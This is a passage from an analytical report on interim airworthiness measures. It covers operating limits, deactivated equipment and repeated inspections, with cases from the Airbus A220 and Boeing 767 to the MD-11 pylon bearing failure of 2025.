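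General Electric and Boeing sought a permanent fix in the engine's control software. A software change suits this fault better than a weather limit because it can protect the engine even if the crew does not recognise the ice crystals.

### Engine speed on the Airbus A220

The limit on the Airbus A220 depends on two cockpit readings. The A220 was designed in Canada, so Transport Canada leads on its safety. In 2019 Swiss International Air Lines had three engine failures on its A220-300s and grounded its A220 fleet on 15 October. Inspections found the engines in "impeccable condition", according to HMG Aerospace, and flights resumed.

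Ten days later Transport Canada (2019) issued an emergency directive that required crews to keep N1 at or below 94% when flying above 29,000 feet. N1 is the rotation speed of the engine's low-pressure shaft as a percentage of a reference value, so 94% N1 does not mean 94% thrust. According to AVweb's *Transport Canada Issues A220 Emergency AD*, the interim order applied to three versions of the Pratt & Whitney engine. Switzerland's regulator issued a similar directive.

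Pilots had to disengage the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, and set power by hand during the climb, because the autothrottle could have taken the engines past the limit. They could use it again once level, but had to keep watching N1. They also had to switch off the wing anti-icing before 35,000 feet and stay out of icing, probably because the system draws hot air from the engines and makes them work harder. According to FlightGlobal, the operator had to report any case where N1 stayed above 94% for more than 20 seconds.

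An A220 crew could tell exactly whether they were inside the limit, and flight recorders could confirm it afterwards. Crews could also easily avoid the cap by staying below 29,000 feet. But nobody knew whether the danger began at 94% and 29,000 feet. Transport Canada stated only that climbs at high thrust and altitude "may be a contributor" to the failures, and that an engine might throw debris into the aircraft. Transport Canada (2020) repeated this in a follow-up directive and noted that the search for the root cause was continuing.

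If the A220's engine failures had another cause, the limit would not help even if crews followed it exactly. The FAA had separately ordered inspections of certain engine parts, which offered some protection in that case. With both measures in place, however, a fall in engine failures would not show which one had worked. For the ATR, by contrast, tanker tests had established the trigger, and the difficulty was getting crews to act on it.

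The FAA (2021) adopted the interim limit for aircraft on the US register in December 2021, more than two years after the emergency directive. It did so through an ordinary proposal with public comment. By then Airbus had a dedicated flight manual supplement for operation above 29,000 feet.

### Older Boeing 737s after Aloha

On 28 April 1988, about 18 feet of the upper cabin tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 at 24,000 feet, between Hilo and Honolulu. A flight attendant was swept out and presumed killed, and eight other people were seriously injured, according to the NTSB's *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*. The NTSB (1989) found that Aloha's maintenance programme had missed fatigue damage and failing bonds along a joint in the aircraft's skin. It also faulted the FAA for not requiring inspection of all the joints that Boeing had proposed checking.

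An airliner's cabin is kept at a higher pressure than the air outside, which puts the skin under tension, and the load grows as the aircraft climbs. The FAA barred older 737s from flying above 23,000 feet until airlines had inspected them, which took about 60 hours of labour per aircraft. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Order Curbs Use of Older 737s*, the agency chose this limit because the hull is not under significant strain below about 24,000 feet.

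The physics does not support so sharp a boundary. If the cabin is kept at the usual equivalent of 8,000 feet, the pressure difference can be calculated from the standard atmosphere:

| Altitude | Pressure difference across the skin |
|---|---|
| 23,000 feet | 5.0 pounds per square inch |
| 24,000 feet | 5.2 |
| 26,000 feet | 5.7 |
| 35,000 feet | 7.5 |

The 23,000-foot limit cut the load by a third compared with cruising at 35,000 feet. Cracks in aluminium grow at a rate roughly proportional to the third or fourth power of the load, so they would also lengthen three to five times more slowly on each flight. But the load was only about 5% lower than at the height where the Aloha cabin failed, which left hardly any margin for a 737 in the same condition. The limit gave much protection only to aircraft with less damage, and inspections had to find the others.

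Crews had no trouble complying, because they only had to read the altimeter. In October 1988 the FAA ordered airlines to replace 7,200 rivets on each of the 291 oldest 737s within three years. Until the airlines had checked the rivet holes electronically for cracks, the planes could fly no higher than 26,000 feet, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA Orders New Rivets in Boeing 737s*. That was 2,000 feet above the altitude of the Aloha failure, so by then the FAA was relying more on the inspections than on the altitude limit to prevent another one.

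## Limits on equipment and software

Besides limiting an aircraft's speed, height or route, a regulator can forbid one function, as the FAA did when it had airlines disconnect the Electra's autopilots. This works if engineers have traced the danger to one system and the aircraft can fly without it. But switching a system off usually reduces another safety margin, such as the spare distance for stopping on a wet runway. The regulator has to decide how much that lost margin matters and whether to make up for it.

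### Thrust reversers on the Boeing 767

After landing, thrust reversers turn part of each engine's airflow forwards to help the brakes. On 26 May 1991 a reverser opened on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed away from Bangkok. The crew lost control and the aircraft broke up in the air, killing all 223 people on board.

Reversers had opened in flight more than 100 times on earlier airliners without causing a loss of control, according to the FAA's *Boeing 767-300ER*, a later review of the accident. Engineers therefore thought an open reverser was dangerous mainly during take-off and landing. To certify the 767, test pilots had fully opened a reverser in flight only at 220 knots, with the engine idling. But the 767's engines sit almost in front of the wing, and at climb power the reversed air spilled over the wing and destroyed much of its lift. Wind tunnel results indicated that the pilots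 could have recovered only by applying full controls within four to six seconds. The airline's owner, Niki Lauda, had tried the same failure in a 767 simulator and recovered easily. But simulators apparently did not reproduce the effect properly, the Los Angeles Times reported in *FAA to Order Review of Braking System* (1991).

Two hydraulic valves had to move before a reverser could open. The first kept pressure out of the system in flight, and the second directed any pressure towards closing the reverser unless the crew selected reverse thrust. However, if a sensor detected a reverser creeping open in flight, a feature called auto-restow could open the first valve to let in pressure and push the reverser shut.

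Tests after the crash showed that contamination could make the second valve move the wrong way when pressure arrived. Inspections found badly adjusted sensors, which could trigger auto-restow by mistake, on about 90% of the aircraft checked. Together, the two faults could open a reverser in flight, and a contaminated valve gave no warning beforehand. Investigators never established which fault had opened the Lauda reverser.

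The FAA ordered inspections on 3 July. On 15 August its *Telegraphic Airworthiness Directive T-91-17-51* (1991) gave airlines seven days to deactivate both thrust reversers on 767s with any of three engine families. Mechanics could start at once because Boeing's guide to flying with faulty equipment already contained the procedure.

The tests had involved only the hydraulic valves used with Pratt & Whitney PW4000 engines. The reversers on the General Electric and Rolls-Royce engines ran on air pressure, but the FAA included them because it could not rule out that contamination would affect their valves too. Eight days later, after a detailed review, the FAA's *Telegraphic Airworthiness Directive T91-18-51* (1991) lifted the restriction on those aircraft. The Los Angeles Times counted 54 PW4000 aircraft that still had to fly without reversers.

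### What the 767 lost on a wet runway

The FAA did not require longer runways for aircraft landing without reversers. Under its rules, test pilots already measure a new aircraft's landing distance on a dry runway without reverse thrust. Airlines multiply the result by 1.67 when planning a flight, and by a further 1.15 if the runway will be wet. The FAA considered these factors conservative enough.

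In practice, crews relied on reversers, and the FAA acknowledged that this benefited them substantially, particularly on wet and slippery runways. Boeing's figures for a smaller aircraft, a 59-tonne 737-900 under maximum braking, show how much the runway surface matters. The figures appear in *Certified versus advisory landing data on Boeing aircraft* (2012), a leaflet from IFALPA, the international pilots' federation.

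| Runway | Stopping distance with reverse thrust | Without reverse thrust | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 860 m | 894 m | 4% |
| Poor braking, such as wet, melting ice | 2,069 m | 2,965 m | 43% |

The wheel brakes provide nearly all the stopping force on a dry runway. Tyres grip poorly on ice, but the thrust reversers push just as hard, so they provide a larger share.

Under the planning factors, a dry distance of 894 metres means an airline would need about 1,720 metres of runway for a wet landing. With poor braking, the 737 would need about 350 metres more than that with its reversers, and about 1,250 metres more without them. Boeing's general comparison, which assumes reverse thrust, shows a margin of 30–40% with good braking but at most 5% with medium braking. Losing the reversers would probably use up that 5%. The FAA's decision was therefore reasonable for dry and moderately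 wet runways, but not for very slippery ones, where the crew would have to find a longer runway or divert.

AeroSafety World (2010) reported that aircraft without reverse thrust were over-represented in overruns on wet runways. The FAA accepted a somewhat higher chance of overruns, which people usually survive, to prevent another accident like the Lauda crash, which nobody survived.

The FAA did compensate for the loss on take-off, when a crew may have to stop from high speed near the end of the runway. The first order added 5% to the runway length calculated for every take-off. The second instead required planners to cut the distance available for an abandoned take-off by 5%, but only on wet or contaminated runways. Such a runway of 3,000 metres then counted as 2,850 metres, and an aircraft that needed more had to take off lighter. The FAA gave no calculation for the 5% in either order.

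### The extra lock

The deactivation lasted less than five months. In October 1991 the FAA ordered airlines to fit an additional isolation valve, separate the controls that opened and closed the reverser, and make the wiring less prone to short circuits. Airlines had until early January 1992 to do the work, and then had to reactivate the reversers. In November 1992 the FAA added repeated inspections and tests.

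The permanent fix was a third lock, called a sync lock. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 767 Series Airplanes Equipped With Pratt & Whitney* (1994) gave airlines three years to fit it. The work took 480 hours per aircraft, and about 88 aircraft worldwide were affected. Fitting the lock ended the repeated inspections, but mechanics then had to test the lock every 4,000 flight hours. Airlines asked to manage these tests under their own maintenance programmes. The FAA refused because the lock was new and could fail without anyone noticing.

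The FAA later required a third lock on the General Electric and Rolls-Royce 767s as well. The contamination fault did not affect them, so the agency had been right to release them from the deactivation, but a reversal at high power would be just as dangerous whatever caused it.

Deactivating a reverser could also leave it poorly secured. To disable a reverser on a later aircraft, a mechanic locks the hydraulic valve and the sync lock, then inserts a pin to hold the reverser shut. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Boeing Model 767-200 and -300 Series Airplanes* (2002), mechanics occasionally locked the valve or the sync lock improperly, leaving only the pin to stop the reverser from opening. Boeing had reported that a reverser partially opened in flight on a 747-400 after such a mistake. Two commenters blamed poor training and procedures. The FAA agreed that better training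 could help, but training had not reduced the mistakes enough, so the agency ordered a stronger pin.

### Radio altimeters and 5G transmitters

A radio altimeter measures an aircraft's height by bouncing a signal off the ground. Crews need it to land in very poor visibility, and automatic landing systems use it to determine when to raise the nose and reduce power. In the United States, new mobile phone transmitters created a risk of interference with it.

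Aircraft radio altimeters use frequencies between 4.2 and 4.4 gigahertz. In March 2020 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio use, opened the band from 3.7 to 3.98 gigahertz to wireless networks, including 5G. The bands do not overlap, but a strong signal in a nearby band can drown out the faint ground echo that an altimeter needs to detect if the receiver does not filter out that signal well. A task force of the aviation standards body RTCA found a major risk of harmful interference, which would be worse at lower altitudes.

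The aircraft had not changed since the FAA approved them. The unsafe condition would arise only when phone companies switched on their transmitters, which the FAA expected on 5 January 2022. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2021) required operators to revise their flight manuals by 4 January. It covered 6,834 aircraft on the US register, from every major manufacturer. Nobody had shown that the altimeters could withstand the signals, so the FAA acted while other agencies were still reviewing the task force's findings.

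At affected airports, crews could not land automatically or use the instrument landing procedures designed for the poorest visibility. They also could not use a head-up display or enhanced vision system all the way to touchdown, or fly certain precise satellite-guided approaches. The FAA named the airports in notices to pilots (NOTAMs) so it could update the list as transmitters came on, without rewriting the directive.

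This restriction reduced the safety margin less than the 767 deactivation did. If fog prevented landings at an affected airport, flights could stay on the ground or divert, and in clear weather crews could still land by eye. The main drawback was cancelled and diverted flights. The FAA estimated that compliance would cost $85 per aircraft, for an hour's work on the manual, but said it could not estimate the disruption without knowing which airports would be affected.

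The ban covered only landings and approaches. Many other automated systems use the radio altimeter, but the FAA did not think they needed immediate action. It later issued at least nine directives on model-specific 5G problems.

An operator could escape the ban at some airports by showing that its combination of aircraft and altimeter tolerated the signals there. The FAA used transmitter data to publish monthly lists of cleared runways. That became unmanageable as the network grew to cover most of the contiguous United States, so in May 2023 the agency replaced the system. Under the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Transport and Commuter Category Airplanes* (2023), what mattered was the equipment on board:

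- An aircraft whose altimeter met a set tolerance could make the restricted landings at any airport in the contiguous United States.
- An aircraft whose altimeter did not meet it could make them at none of those airports from July 2023.

Some altimeters already met the standard, while others needed a filter or had to be replaced. The FAA had proposed that scheduled airlines modify all their remaining aircraft by 1 February 2024, and its final rule kept a modification requirement.

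Some manufacturers and an airline objected to putting the limits in the flight manual, since the limits did not concern a particular aircraft. The FAA kept them there because pilots must obey the manual's limitations section.

An airworthiness directive binds aircraft operators, so the FAA could not use one to make phone companies reduce their signals. In March 2023 AT&T, Verizon, T-Mobile and UScellular voluntarily agreed to limit their transmissions. The FAA's decision to let tolerant aircraft land anywhere depended on those voluntary limits. It also depended on transmitter locations and the mostly flat ground around airports, which made interference less likely than the agency had expected. The FAA treated the 2023 directive as an interim action because it expected a new technical standard for altimeters.

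### Engine anti-ice on the Boeing 737 MAX

Engine anti-ice sends hot air from the engine to its inlet, the ring at the front of the housing, to stop ice forming there and breaking off into the engine. In June 2023 Boeing told the FAA that tests and analysis had shown the inlet on the 737 MAX could overheat if the crew left the system on for more than five minutes in dry air at certain combinations of altitude, temperature and engine speed.

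Pieces of an overheated Boeing 737 MAX engine inlet could break off and smash a window or hit other parts of the aircraft, possibly causing the pilots to lose control, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Warns of Safety Hazard from Overheating Engine Housing on Boeing Max* (2023). The FAA published a directive on 10 August, effective 25 August, ordering a flight manual limit that forbids using engine anti-ice in dry air for more than five minutes. ch-aviation's *FAA flags issue with certain B737 MAX engine inlets* (2023) reported 1,187 affected aircraft worldwide, including 402 in the United States.

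The five-minute limit is difficult because crews still need the system in icing. They must switch it on when they enter icing cloud and off soon after leaving. The inlet may overheat if they forget to switch it off, and ice may form if they switch it off too early or fail to switch it on again. Before the directive, a crew passing through broken cloud could leave the system on as a precaution. Now they can do that only across short gaps.

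Entering cloud gives crews a clear cue to act, but they have no outside cue when five minutes in dry air have passed, and by then they may be busy with a descent or a radio call. Compliance with the directive depends on pilots remembering the limit or timing it themselves.

Even careful crews would sometimes forget to turn off engine anti-ice. If each of the 1,187 aircraft made five flights a day, crews used engine anti-ice on one flight in ten, and they left it on too long once in 1,000 uses, the fleet would have more than 200 lapses a year. These rates are invented, since the FAA has no established way to estimate them.

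Most lapses would probably do no harm, because the inlet overheats only under certain conditions. There had been no reports of overheating on airline flights when the FAA issued the directive, according to an Associated Press story quoted in *B 737 Max*, a travellers' forum thread. That suggests the dangerous combination is rare, although crews may also have avoided it by switching the system off promptly out of habit.

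The rule is therefore reasonable as a temporary measure, since it reduces a danger that was already rare, but much weaker as a permanent one. With the 767's pins, the FAA concluded that training had not prevented enough mistakes and changed the part. The equivalent on the MAX would be an inlet that can withstand the heat, or a system that switches itself off.

Aviation Week's *Boeing Redesigning 737 MAX Nacelle Part Following Anti-Ice Testing Discovery* reported that Boeing was redesigning the part and that the limit would apply until the fix was complete. It is unclear whether Boeing has finished the redesign or whether the limit still applies to every MAX in 2026.

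### Flight-control software on the Airbus A320

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancun to Newark began to descend without a command from its pilots. The descent lasted several seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to Scramble's *EASA issues EAD for A320-family* (2025). Airbus traced the problem to the elevator and aileron computer (ELAC), which sends commands to the tail panels that raise and lower the nose. It found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the computer.

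A recent software update, version L104, introduced the weakness. In the worst case, the computer could move the tail panels far enough to overload the aircraft's structure, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive*.

On 28 November Airbus told airlines to replace the software before the next flight. EASA, the lead safety regulator for the A320, issued an emergency directive the same day, and the FAA followed with its own. Once EASA's order took effect at the end of 29 November, affected aircraft could not carry passengers until mechanics had replaced the software, though airlines could still fly them to a repair base. About 6,000 aircraft needed the work, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s* (2025).

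For most affected aircraft, the fix was to reinstall the previous software version, L103+. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, or about 18,000 hours for the whole fleet. Mechanics could do the work between flights. Some older aircraft needed a new computer instead, according to ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* (2025).

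The 767s lost the use of their thrust reversers, but the A320s kept a working flight-control computer and lost only what the update had added. The earlier software had already been in service, so Airbus did not have to design and test a new version. Redesigning a part takes much longer, as airlines with Trent 1000 engines had found.

Airlines could not carry passengers on an affected A320-type aircraft until the correction had been made. For an aircraft at a maintenance base with the software ready to load, that could mean a delay of a few hours, but an aircraft that needed a new computer was grounded until one arrived. The ch-aviation report emphasised that the A320 types were not grounded, which is correct in the sense that airlines could meet the condition for flying. The MD-11 directive issued the same month, by contrast, specified no method for doing so. Airbus warned airlines that aircraft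 without the correction "may be grounded" by EASA's directive.

The size of the fleet helps explain the urgency. If 6,000 aircraft each fly ten hours a day with 180 people on board, an individual risk of about 1 in 3.6 million per flight hour is enough to reach the FAA's guideline of three expected deaths in a day. That risk is well below the 1 in a million at which the FAA considers urgent action on individual risk alone.

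EASA's deadline was much stricter than its table of reaction times suggests. The table allows about 15 flight hours even for a defect that would destroy an aircraft once in 100,000 flight hours. At that rate, a fleet of this size would lose an aircraft about every 40 hours. No such losses occurred in the 29 days between the JetBlue flight and the order, so the average risk was far lower, unless few aircraft had the update for most of that time. But the danger depended on bursts of solar radiation, and a quiet month was weak evidence about the next burst. The software change was quick, so EASA had little reason to wait for a better estimate.

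EASA's *AD 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency directive. The agency kept the requirement to correct affected aircraft before their next flight, revised its definitions of affected and acceptable computers, and offered airlines other ways to comply.

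## Repeated inspections as the condition for flying

Mechanics could remove the A320's faulty software in a few hours, but they can rarely fix metal fatigue that quickly, because a redesigned part takes months or years to arrive and nobody knows in advance which aircraft have cracks. Regulators often let the affected type keep flying on condition that operators inspect the part repeatedly. Crews fly at their normal speeds and heights, and their safety depends on a mechanic finding the crack after it is large enough to detect and before the part breaks.

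Inspection can fail in three ways. The interval may be too long for how fast the crack grows. The mechanic may inspect on time but miss the damage. The inspection may also never happen, because the operator skips it or no regulator has ordered it.

### How engineers set the interval

A fatigue crack lengthens slightly each time the part is loaded and unloaded. In most of an airliner's structure the main loads come once per flight, so engineers count flights, called cycles, rather than hours. They need to know two crack sizes. The detectable size is the smallest crack that the chosen inspection method finds reliably. It may be about a millimetre for an electrical probe held against the metal, but several centimetres for a mechanic with a torch. The critical size is the length at which the part can no longer carry the heaviest load it might meet.

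The growth period is the number of flights a crack takes to get from the detectable size to the critical size. Engineers divide it by the number of chances they want to find the crack:

interval = growth period ÷ number of chances

Regulators normally want at least two inspections in the time a crack takes to grow from detectable size to failure. If the interval between inspections were as long as that growth period, a crack slightly too small to detect at one inspection would be inspected only once more before the part broke, and a single mistake by the mechanic would be enough to lose the aircraft.

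The growth period itself comes from tests and calculation. For a small crack in a metal where growth speeds up with the fourth power of the load, as it roughly does in aluminium, the formula is:

growth period = K × (1/a − 1/c)

Here a is the detectable size, c is the critical size, and K depends on the metal and the load. If the critical size is 20 mm, the term in brackets is 0.95 for an instrument that can find 1 mm cracks and 0.45 for one that can find them only at 2 mm. The growth period with the 2 mm instrument is less than half as long, so mechanics must inspect more than twice as often. Strengthening the part until it could survive a 40 mm crack would raise the term only from 0.95 to 0.975. Because a crack is small for most of the time it is growing, a better instrument gives mechanics far more time to find it than a tougher part does.

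K is also sensitive to errors. If the real load is 19% higher than engineers assumed, the crack grows twice as fast.

The wait before the first inspection is usually much longer than the interval between later ones, because a new part takes time to develop a crack. Engineers set this wait, called the threshold, from fatigue tests, or by assuming that the part left the factory with a tiny flaw and calculating how long the flaw would take to become dangerous.

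### What two chances are worth

If a crack takes 10,000 flights to grow from detectable to critical and mechanics inspect every 5,000 flights, they have two chances to find it. If each inspection finds 90% of cracks, the chance that both inspections miss it is 10% of 10%, or 1%.

That figure worsens quickly if the crack grows faster than the engineers assumed and the interval stays the same.

| Actual growth period | Inspections before the part breaks | Cracks that nobody finds in time |
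|---|---|---|
| 10,000 flights, as assumed | 2 | 1% |
| 7,500 flights | 1 or 2 | 5.5% |
| 5,000 flights | 1 | 10% |
| 2,500 flights | 0 or 1 | 55% |

In the last row, half the cracks appear and break the part between two inspections, and mechanics miss a tenth of the other half at the only inspection before the part breaks. To bring missed cracks back to 1%, mechanics would have to inspect every 1,250 flights. If cracks grow twice as fast, mechanics miss ten times as many, and the expected deaths in the FAA's fleet risk formula rise as well.

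The 1% estimate also depends on the two inspections being independent, and often they are not. A crack may lie behind a fitting or inside a part, where the method cannot reach it however often mechanics repeat it. Suppose 5% of cracks lie in such places and each inspection finds nearly 95% of the others, which is still 90% of all cracks. Two inspections then miss about 5.3% of all cracks, about five times the original estimate, and even ten would miss 5%.

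### Cracks inside a hollow fan blade

Some older Boeing 777s have Pratt & Whitney PW4000 engines with hollow titanium fan blades. A crack can start on the inner surface of a blade, where mechanics can't see it. The manufacturer therefore used thermal acoustic imaging, in which a technician vibrates the blade with ultrasound while an infrared camera watches. The faces of a crack rub together and heat up, which the camera shows as a warm spot.

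On 13 February 2018, a blade broke off in an engine of a United Airlines 777 nearing Honolulu, and much of the engine's outer covering tore away. The crew landed safely. The NTSB found that technicians had imaged the blade in 2010 and 2015, and that a warm spot had appeared where the crack later broke through. The technicians had attributed the spot to the paint. Pratt & Whitney classed the imaging method as a new and emerging technology and so had never set up formal training for the people who used it. The blade failed between inspections, but the imaging had already shown the crack. With a shorter interval, the same technicians could have misread the spot again.

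In 2019 the FAA made the imaging compulsory every 6,500 flights. On 20 February 2021 a blade broke on another United 777 just after take-off from Denver, and pieces of the engine fell on a suburb. Nobody was hurt. The blade had made 2,979 flights since its last inspection in 2016, less than half the interval. The NTSB blamed an inspection that missed faint signs of cracking and an interval long enough for the crack to grow until the blade broke.

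After the 2018 failure, reviewers re-examined earlier images, including this blade's from 2016, and left the blade in service. Reviewing the same images twice is much less useful than inspecting a blade twice some time apart, because the crack is no larger in the second review.

Inspecting every 6,500 flights gives two chances to detect a crack only if the crack takes at least 13,000 flights to grow to failure. The Denver blade went from faint signs to complete failure in 2,979 flights, so two chances would have required an interval of no more than about 1,500. Three days after it failed, the FAA ordered operators to inspect every affected blade before the next flight, and the repeat interval fell to 1,000 flights. At that interval, technicians would have imaged the Denver blade twice more before it broke. The FAA was already considering a change because a blade had failed on a Japan Airlines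 777 in December 2020.

### The DC-10 cargo door

Regulators sometimes know about a fault but leave the manufacturer to advise on the remedy. A well-known example is the rear cargo door of the McDonnell Douglas DC-10, a three-engine airliner that entered service in 1971. The fault was in the door's design rather than caused by fatigue, but the remedy included an inspection before every flight.

The door opened outwards, so cabin pressure pushed it open instead of holding it shut. Electric motors drove a row of latches closed. A ground handler then pulled down an outside handle, which slid locking pins behind the latches and shut a small vent. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins were meant to jam and stop the handle, warning the handler. But the linkage was so flexible that a strong pull could bend it. The handle then went down, the vent closed and the warning light in the cockpit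 went out, although the latches were not locked.

On 12 June 1972, a cargo door blew off an American Airlines DC-10 carrying 67 people at nearly 12,000 feet over Windsor, Ontario. The cargo hold lost its pressure at once, and the air in the cabin above pushed part of the floor down onto the control cables beneath it. The pilots kept enough control to land in Detroit, and nobody died.

The NTSB recommended that the FAA require a lock whose handle could not close unless the pins were in place, and vents to stop the floor from collapsing. The FAA's regional staff had prepared a directive on the door, but the head of the FAA agreed with the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division that service bulletins would be enough. Airlines were to fit a support plate to stiffen the linkage and a small window through which ground staff could check the pins.

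On 3 March 1974 the same door blew off a Turkish Airlines DC-10 shortly after it left Paris. The aircraft was almost full, so the floor carried a much greater load than over Windsor. The floor gave way, the crew lost the controls to the tail, and all 346 people on board died.

The French investigators found that the Turkish aircraft had the window but not the support plate, although the factory's records showed the plate as fitted. Nobody did the inspection through the window before departure, and the handler who shut the door had not been instructed to do it.

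The FAA issued a directive after the crash. An earlier directive would have required every airline to fit the plate and given inspectors a legal reason to check. It might still have missed this aircraft, because an airline relying on the factory's records would have believed it already complied. The FAA would have needed to require someone to open the door panel and look for the plate.

### A directive still in draft

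The FAA did decide to issue a directive for the CFM56-7B, the engine of the Boeing 737-700 and its sister models, but had not finished it when a passenger died in 2018. On 27 August 2016, a fan blade broke at its root on a Southwest Airlines 737 flying from New Orleans to Orlando. Part of the engine's inlet tore a hole in the cabin wall, and the crew made an emergency landing at Pensacola. The blade had made 38,152 flights.

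The manufacturer, CFM International, developed an ultrasonic test that mechanics could do without sending the engine to a workshop, and recommended it to airlines in 2017. On 25 August 2017, almost a year after the failure, the FAA proposed to make the test compulsory. It was still working on the final rule on 17 April 2018, when a blade broke on another Southwest 737 as it climbed out of New York. A piece of the engine cowling smashed a cabin window, and the passenger beside it was pulled partly through the opening and died.

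This blade had made 32,636 flights. Three days after the accident, the FAA issued an emergency directive that gave operators 20 days to test every blade with 30,000 flights or more. Both broken blades had made at least that many. In May the FAA extended the tests to blades with 20,000 flights and required repeat tests every 3,000 flights, an interval it later cut to 1,600.

Slow rulemaking was only part of the problem. EASA's own directive took effect on 2 April 2018 but gave operators nine months to do the first test. If the FAA had issued its rule in November 2017, soon after comments closed, and allowed the same nine months, Southwest would have had until August 2018. Only a short deadline would have forced a test of this blade before April, and the FAA had not judged one failure without casualties urgent enough to justify such a deadline.

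An inspection before the proposal had also failed to detect the crack. The NTSB concluded that the crack had probably started before the blade's last overhaul in 2012, 10,712 flights before the accident. Mechanics at the overhaul checked the blade with a fluorescent dye that seeps into surface cracks, but found no cracks. The crack may have been too small for the dye to reveal, or the mechanics may have missed it. CFM later switched to a more sensitive electrical method for overhauls.

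### Warnings about the MD-11's engine mount

The UPS MD-11 freighter that crashed at Louisville on 4 November 2025 had passed every inspection the airline required. The crash killed three crew members and 12 people on the ground.

At the rear of each wing engine's pylon, two metal lugs hold a spherical bearing, and a bolt through the bearing joins the pylon to the wing. The bearing has a steel ball inside a ring called the race, which has a groove on its inner surface. NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Investigative Update* describes a race that had split into two rings, with fatigue cracks that had started around the whole edge of the groove and covered about three-quarters of the broken surface. The lugs had cracked too, and when they broke, the engine and pylon came off.

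In February 2011 Boeing, which had merged with the MD-11's manufacturer in 1997, told operators in a service letter that these bearing races had split four times on three aircraft, each time starting at the same groove. Boeing wrote that such a failure would not endanger the flight. It recommended a visual check that the two halves of the race had not slid out beyond the lugs, and offered a bearing without the groove. Airlines could keep the old bearing until it became unserviceable, and could then replace it with another of the same design.

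That judgement about safety mattered because the FAA needs an unsafe condition to issue a directive, and Boeing's letter described only a nuisance. David Springer, who oversees maintenance at UPS, testified that Boeing's letters made the problem "sound almost benign", according to AJC's *Years before UPS plane crash, similar flaws were recorded* (2026). Investigators eventually found records of ten earlier failures, but operators had reported only four of them to the FAA. FAA officials testified that four reports spread over years would not have revealed a trend.

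UPS also never adopted the more detailed bearing check. According to *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed before engine flew* (Funk, 2026), the airline told the NTSB that Boeing had added the procedure to the maintenance manual, which describes how to do a job, but not to the approved maintenance schedule, which determines whether an airline has to do it. UPS's maintenance contractor said the airline had asked it to look only for corrosion. UPS and the contractor both have an interest in blaming Boeing, but both cite the same contradiction in Boeing's letter, which called for changes to the bearing inspection and described the existing requirements as sufficient.

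The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* gives the inspection schedule for the left rear mount of the aircraft that crashed. The aircraft had made 21,043 flights.

| Check | Interval | Last done | Next due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greasing the bearing | 24 months or 4,800 hours | 18 October 2025 | October 2027 at the latest |
| General and detailed visual inspection | 72 months | 28 October 2021 | October 2027 |
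| Special detailed inspection of the lugs | First at 29,200 flights | Never | After about 8,200 more flights |
| Special detailed inspection of the wing fitting | First at 28,000 flights | Never | After about 7,000 more flights |

Mechanics had greased the pylon bearings 17 days before the crash, but the job did not include looking for a split race. The bearing sits inside the wing fitting, which hides most of it from view.

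### How the MD-11's first inspection moved

The special inspection of the lugs was originally due at 19,900 flights. In 2015 Boeing asked the FAA to raise the threshold to about 29,200 flights so that airlines could combine the inspection with other heavy maintenance. WTOP News' *NTSB* (2026) reports testimony that Boeing relied on data from the aircraft's original certification and did not appear to account for seven bearing failures already on record. The FAA approved the request after a month without asking for more information. Under the original threshold, UPS would have had to inspect the lugs 1,143 flights before the aircraft crashed.

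The longer threshold may well have led to 15 deaths, but the original threshold of 19,900 flights was also too late for the bearing. NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said the failures recorded from 2002 to 2009 had all happened between 6,058 and 13,650 flights.

The cause was how Boeing had classified the parts. AVweb's *NTSB Hearing Turns To MD-11 Pylon Design* reports that Boeing had treated the lugs, but not the bearing, as principal structural elements, the parts for which engineers must show that inspections or life limits will deal with cracks in time. An FAA witness said the bearing should have been classified as one too, because its failure could weaken the lugs' resistance to fatigue. A threshold calculated for lugs around a sound bearing is too long once the bearing has split, just as the 5,000-flight interval in the earlier example is too long for a crack that grows faster than planned.

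FedEx, the other large operator, had inspected its pylons more often. Its managers told employees at a meeting that the airline had done some work on the pylons and inspected them at every heavy check, every two years, since 2008, according to FreightWaves' *FedEx’s MD-11 comeback to start with short cargo flight to Miami*. It had replaced bearings that showed early wear and, in one case, a lug. Having to replace the lug may have been a sign that a worn bearing could damage the part around it, although ordinary wear could also explain it.

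### From grounding to a 4,000-flight limit

When the FAA grounded the MD-11 and its older relatives in November 2025, nobody yet knew about the fault in the aft pylon mount bearing. Inspections later found displaced bearing races on one DC-10. *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs* (Lee, 2026) reports the same fault on three of UPS's 26 other MD-11s. This fault had preceded the crash, and none of the scheduled checks on those three aircraft had led to a repair.

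In 1960, airlines inspected the Electra's wings without knowing that the engine mounts were the weak point. The FAA avoided that mistake with the MD-11 by keeping the fleet on the ground until it had approved an inspection method, which took six months.

In May 2026 the FAA accepted Boeing's plan, which requires airlines to fit a new bearing before an aircraft flies again and replace it every 4,000 flights. A replacement limit does not depend on a mechanic seeing a crack inside a hidden part. The limit is about two-thirds of 6,058 flights, the shortest life in Homendy's figures. That would be a thin margin for the old bearing, but FreightWaves reports that the replacements are redesigned.

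For the repair, FedEx planned to send technicians to 16 places around the world to remove the pylons from 29 parked aircraft and ship the pylons to its workshops in Indianapolis and Memphis. It expected the grounding to cost up to $175 million, according to AVweb's *FedEx Resumes MD-11 Operations*. UPS retired its MD-11s instead. Morgan McGarvey, who represents Louisville in Congress, had asked the FAA in April to ground the type permanently.

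FedEx was still flying MD-11s in late November 2026 and plans to do so until 2032. On 25 November one of them overran a runway in Miami after landing in the rain, but no one was injured. IBTimes UK's *FedEx Cargo Jet Overruns Miami Airport Runway, Disrupting Thanksgiving Travel* reports that neither FedEx nor the airport gave a cause, and nothing so far connects the accident to the engine mounts. A year after the Louisville crash, the NTSB had not published its final report on it.

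### The MD-80 cancellations of 2008

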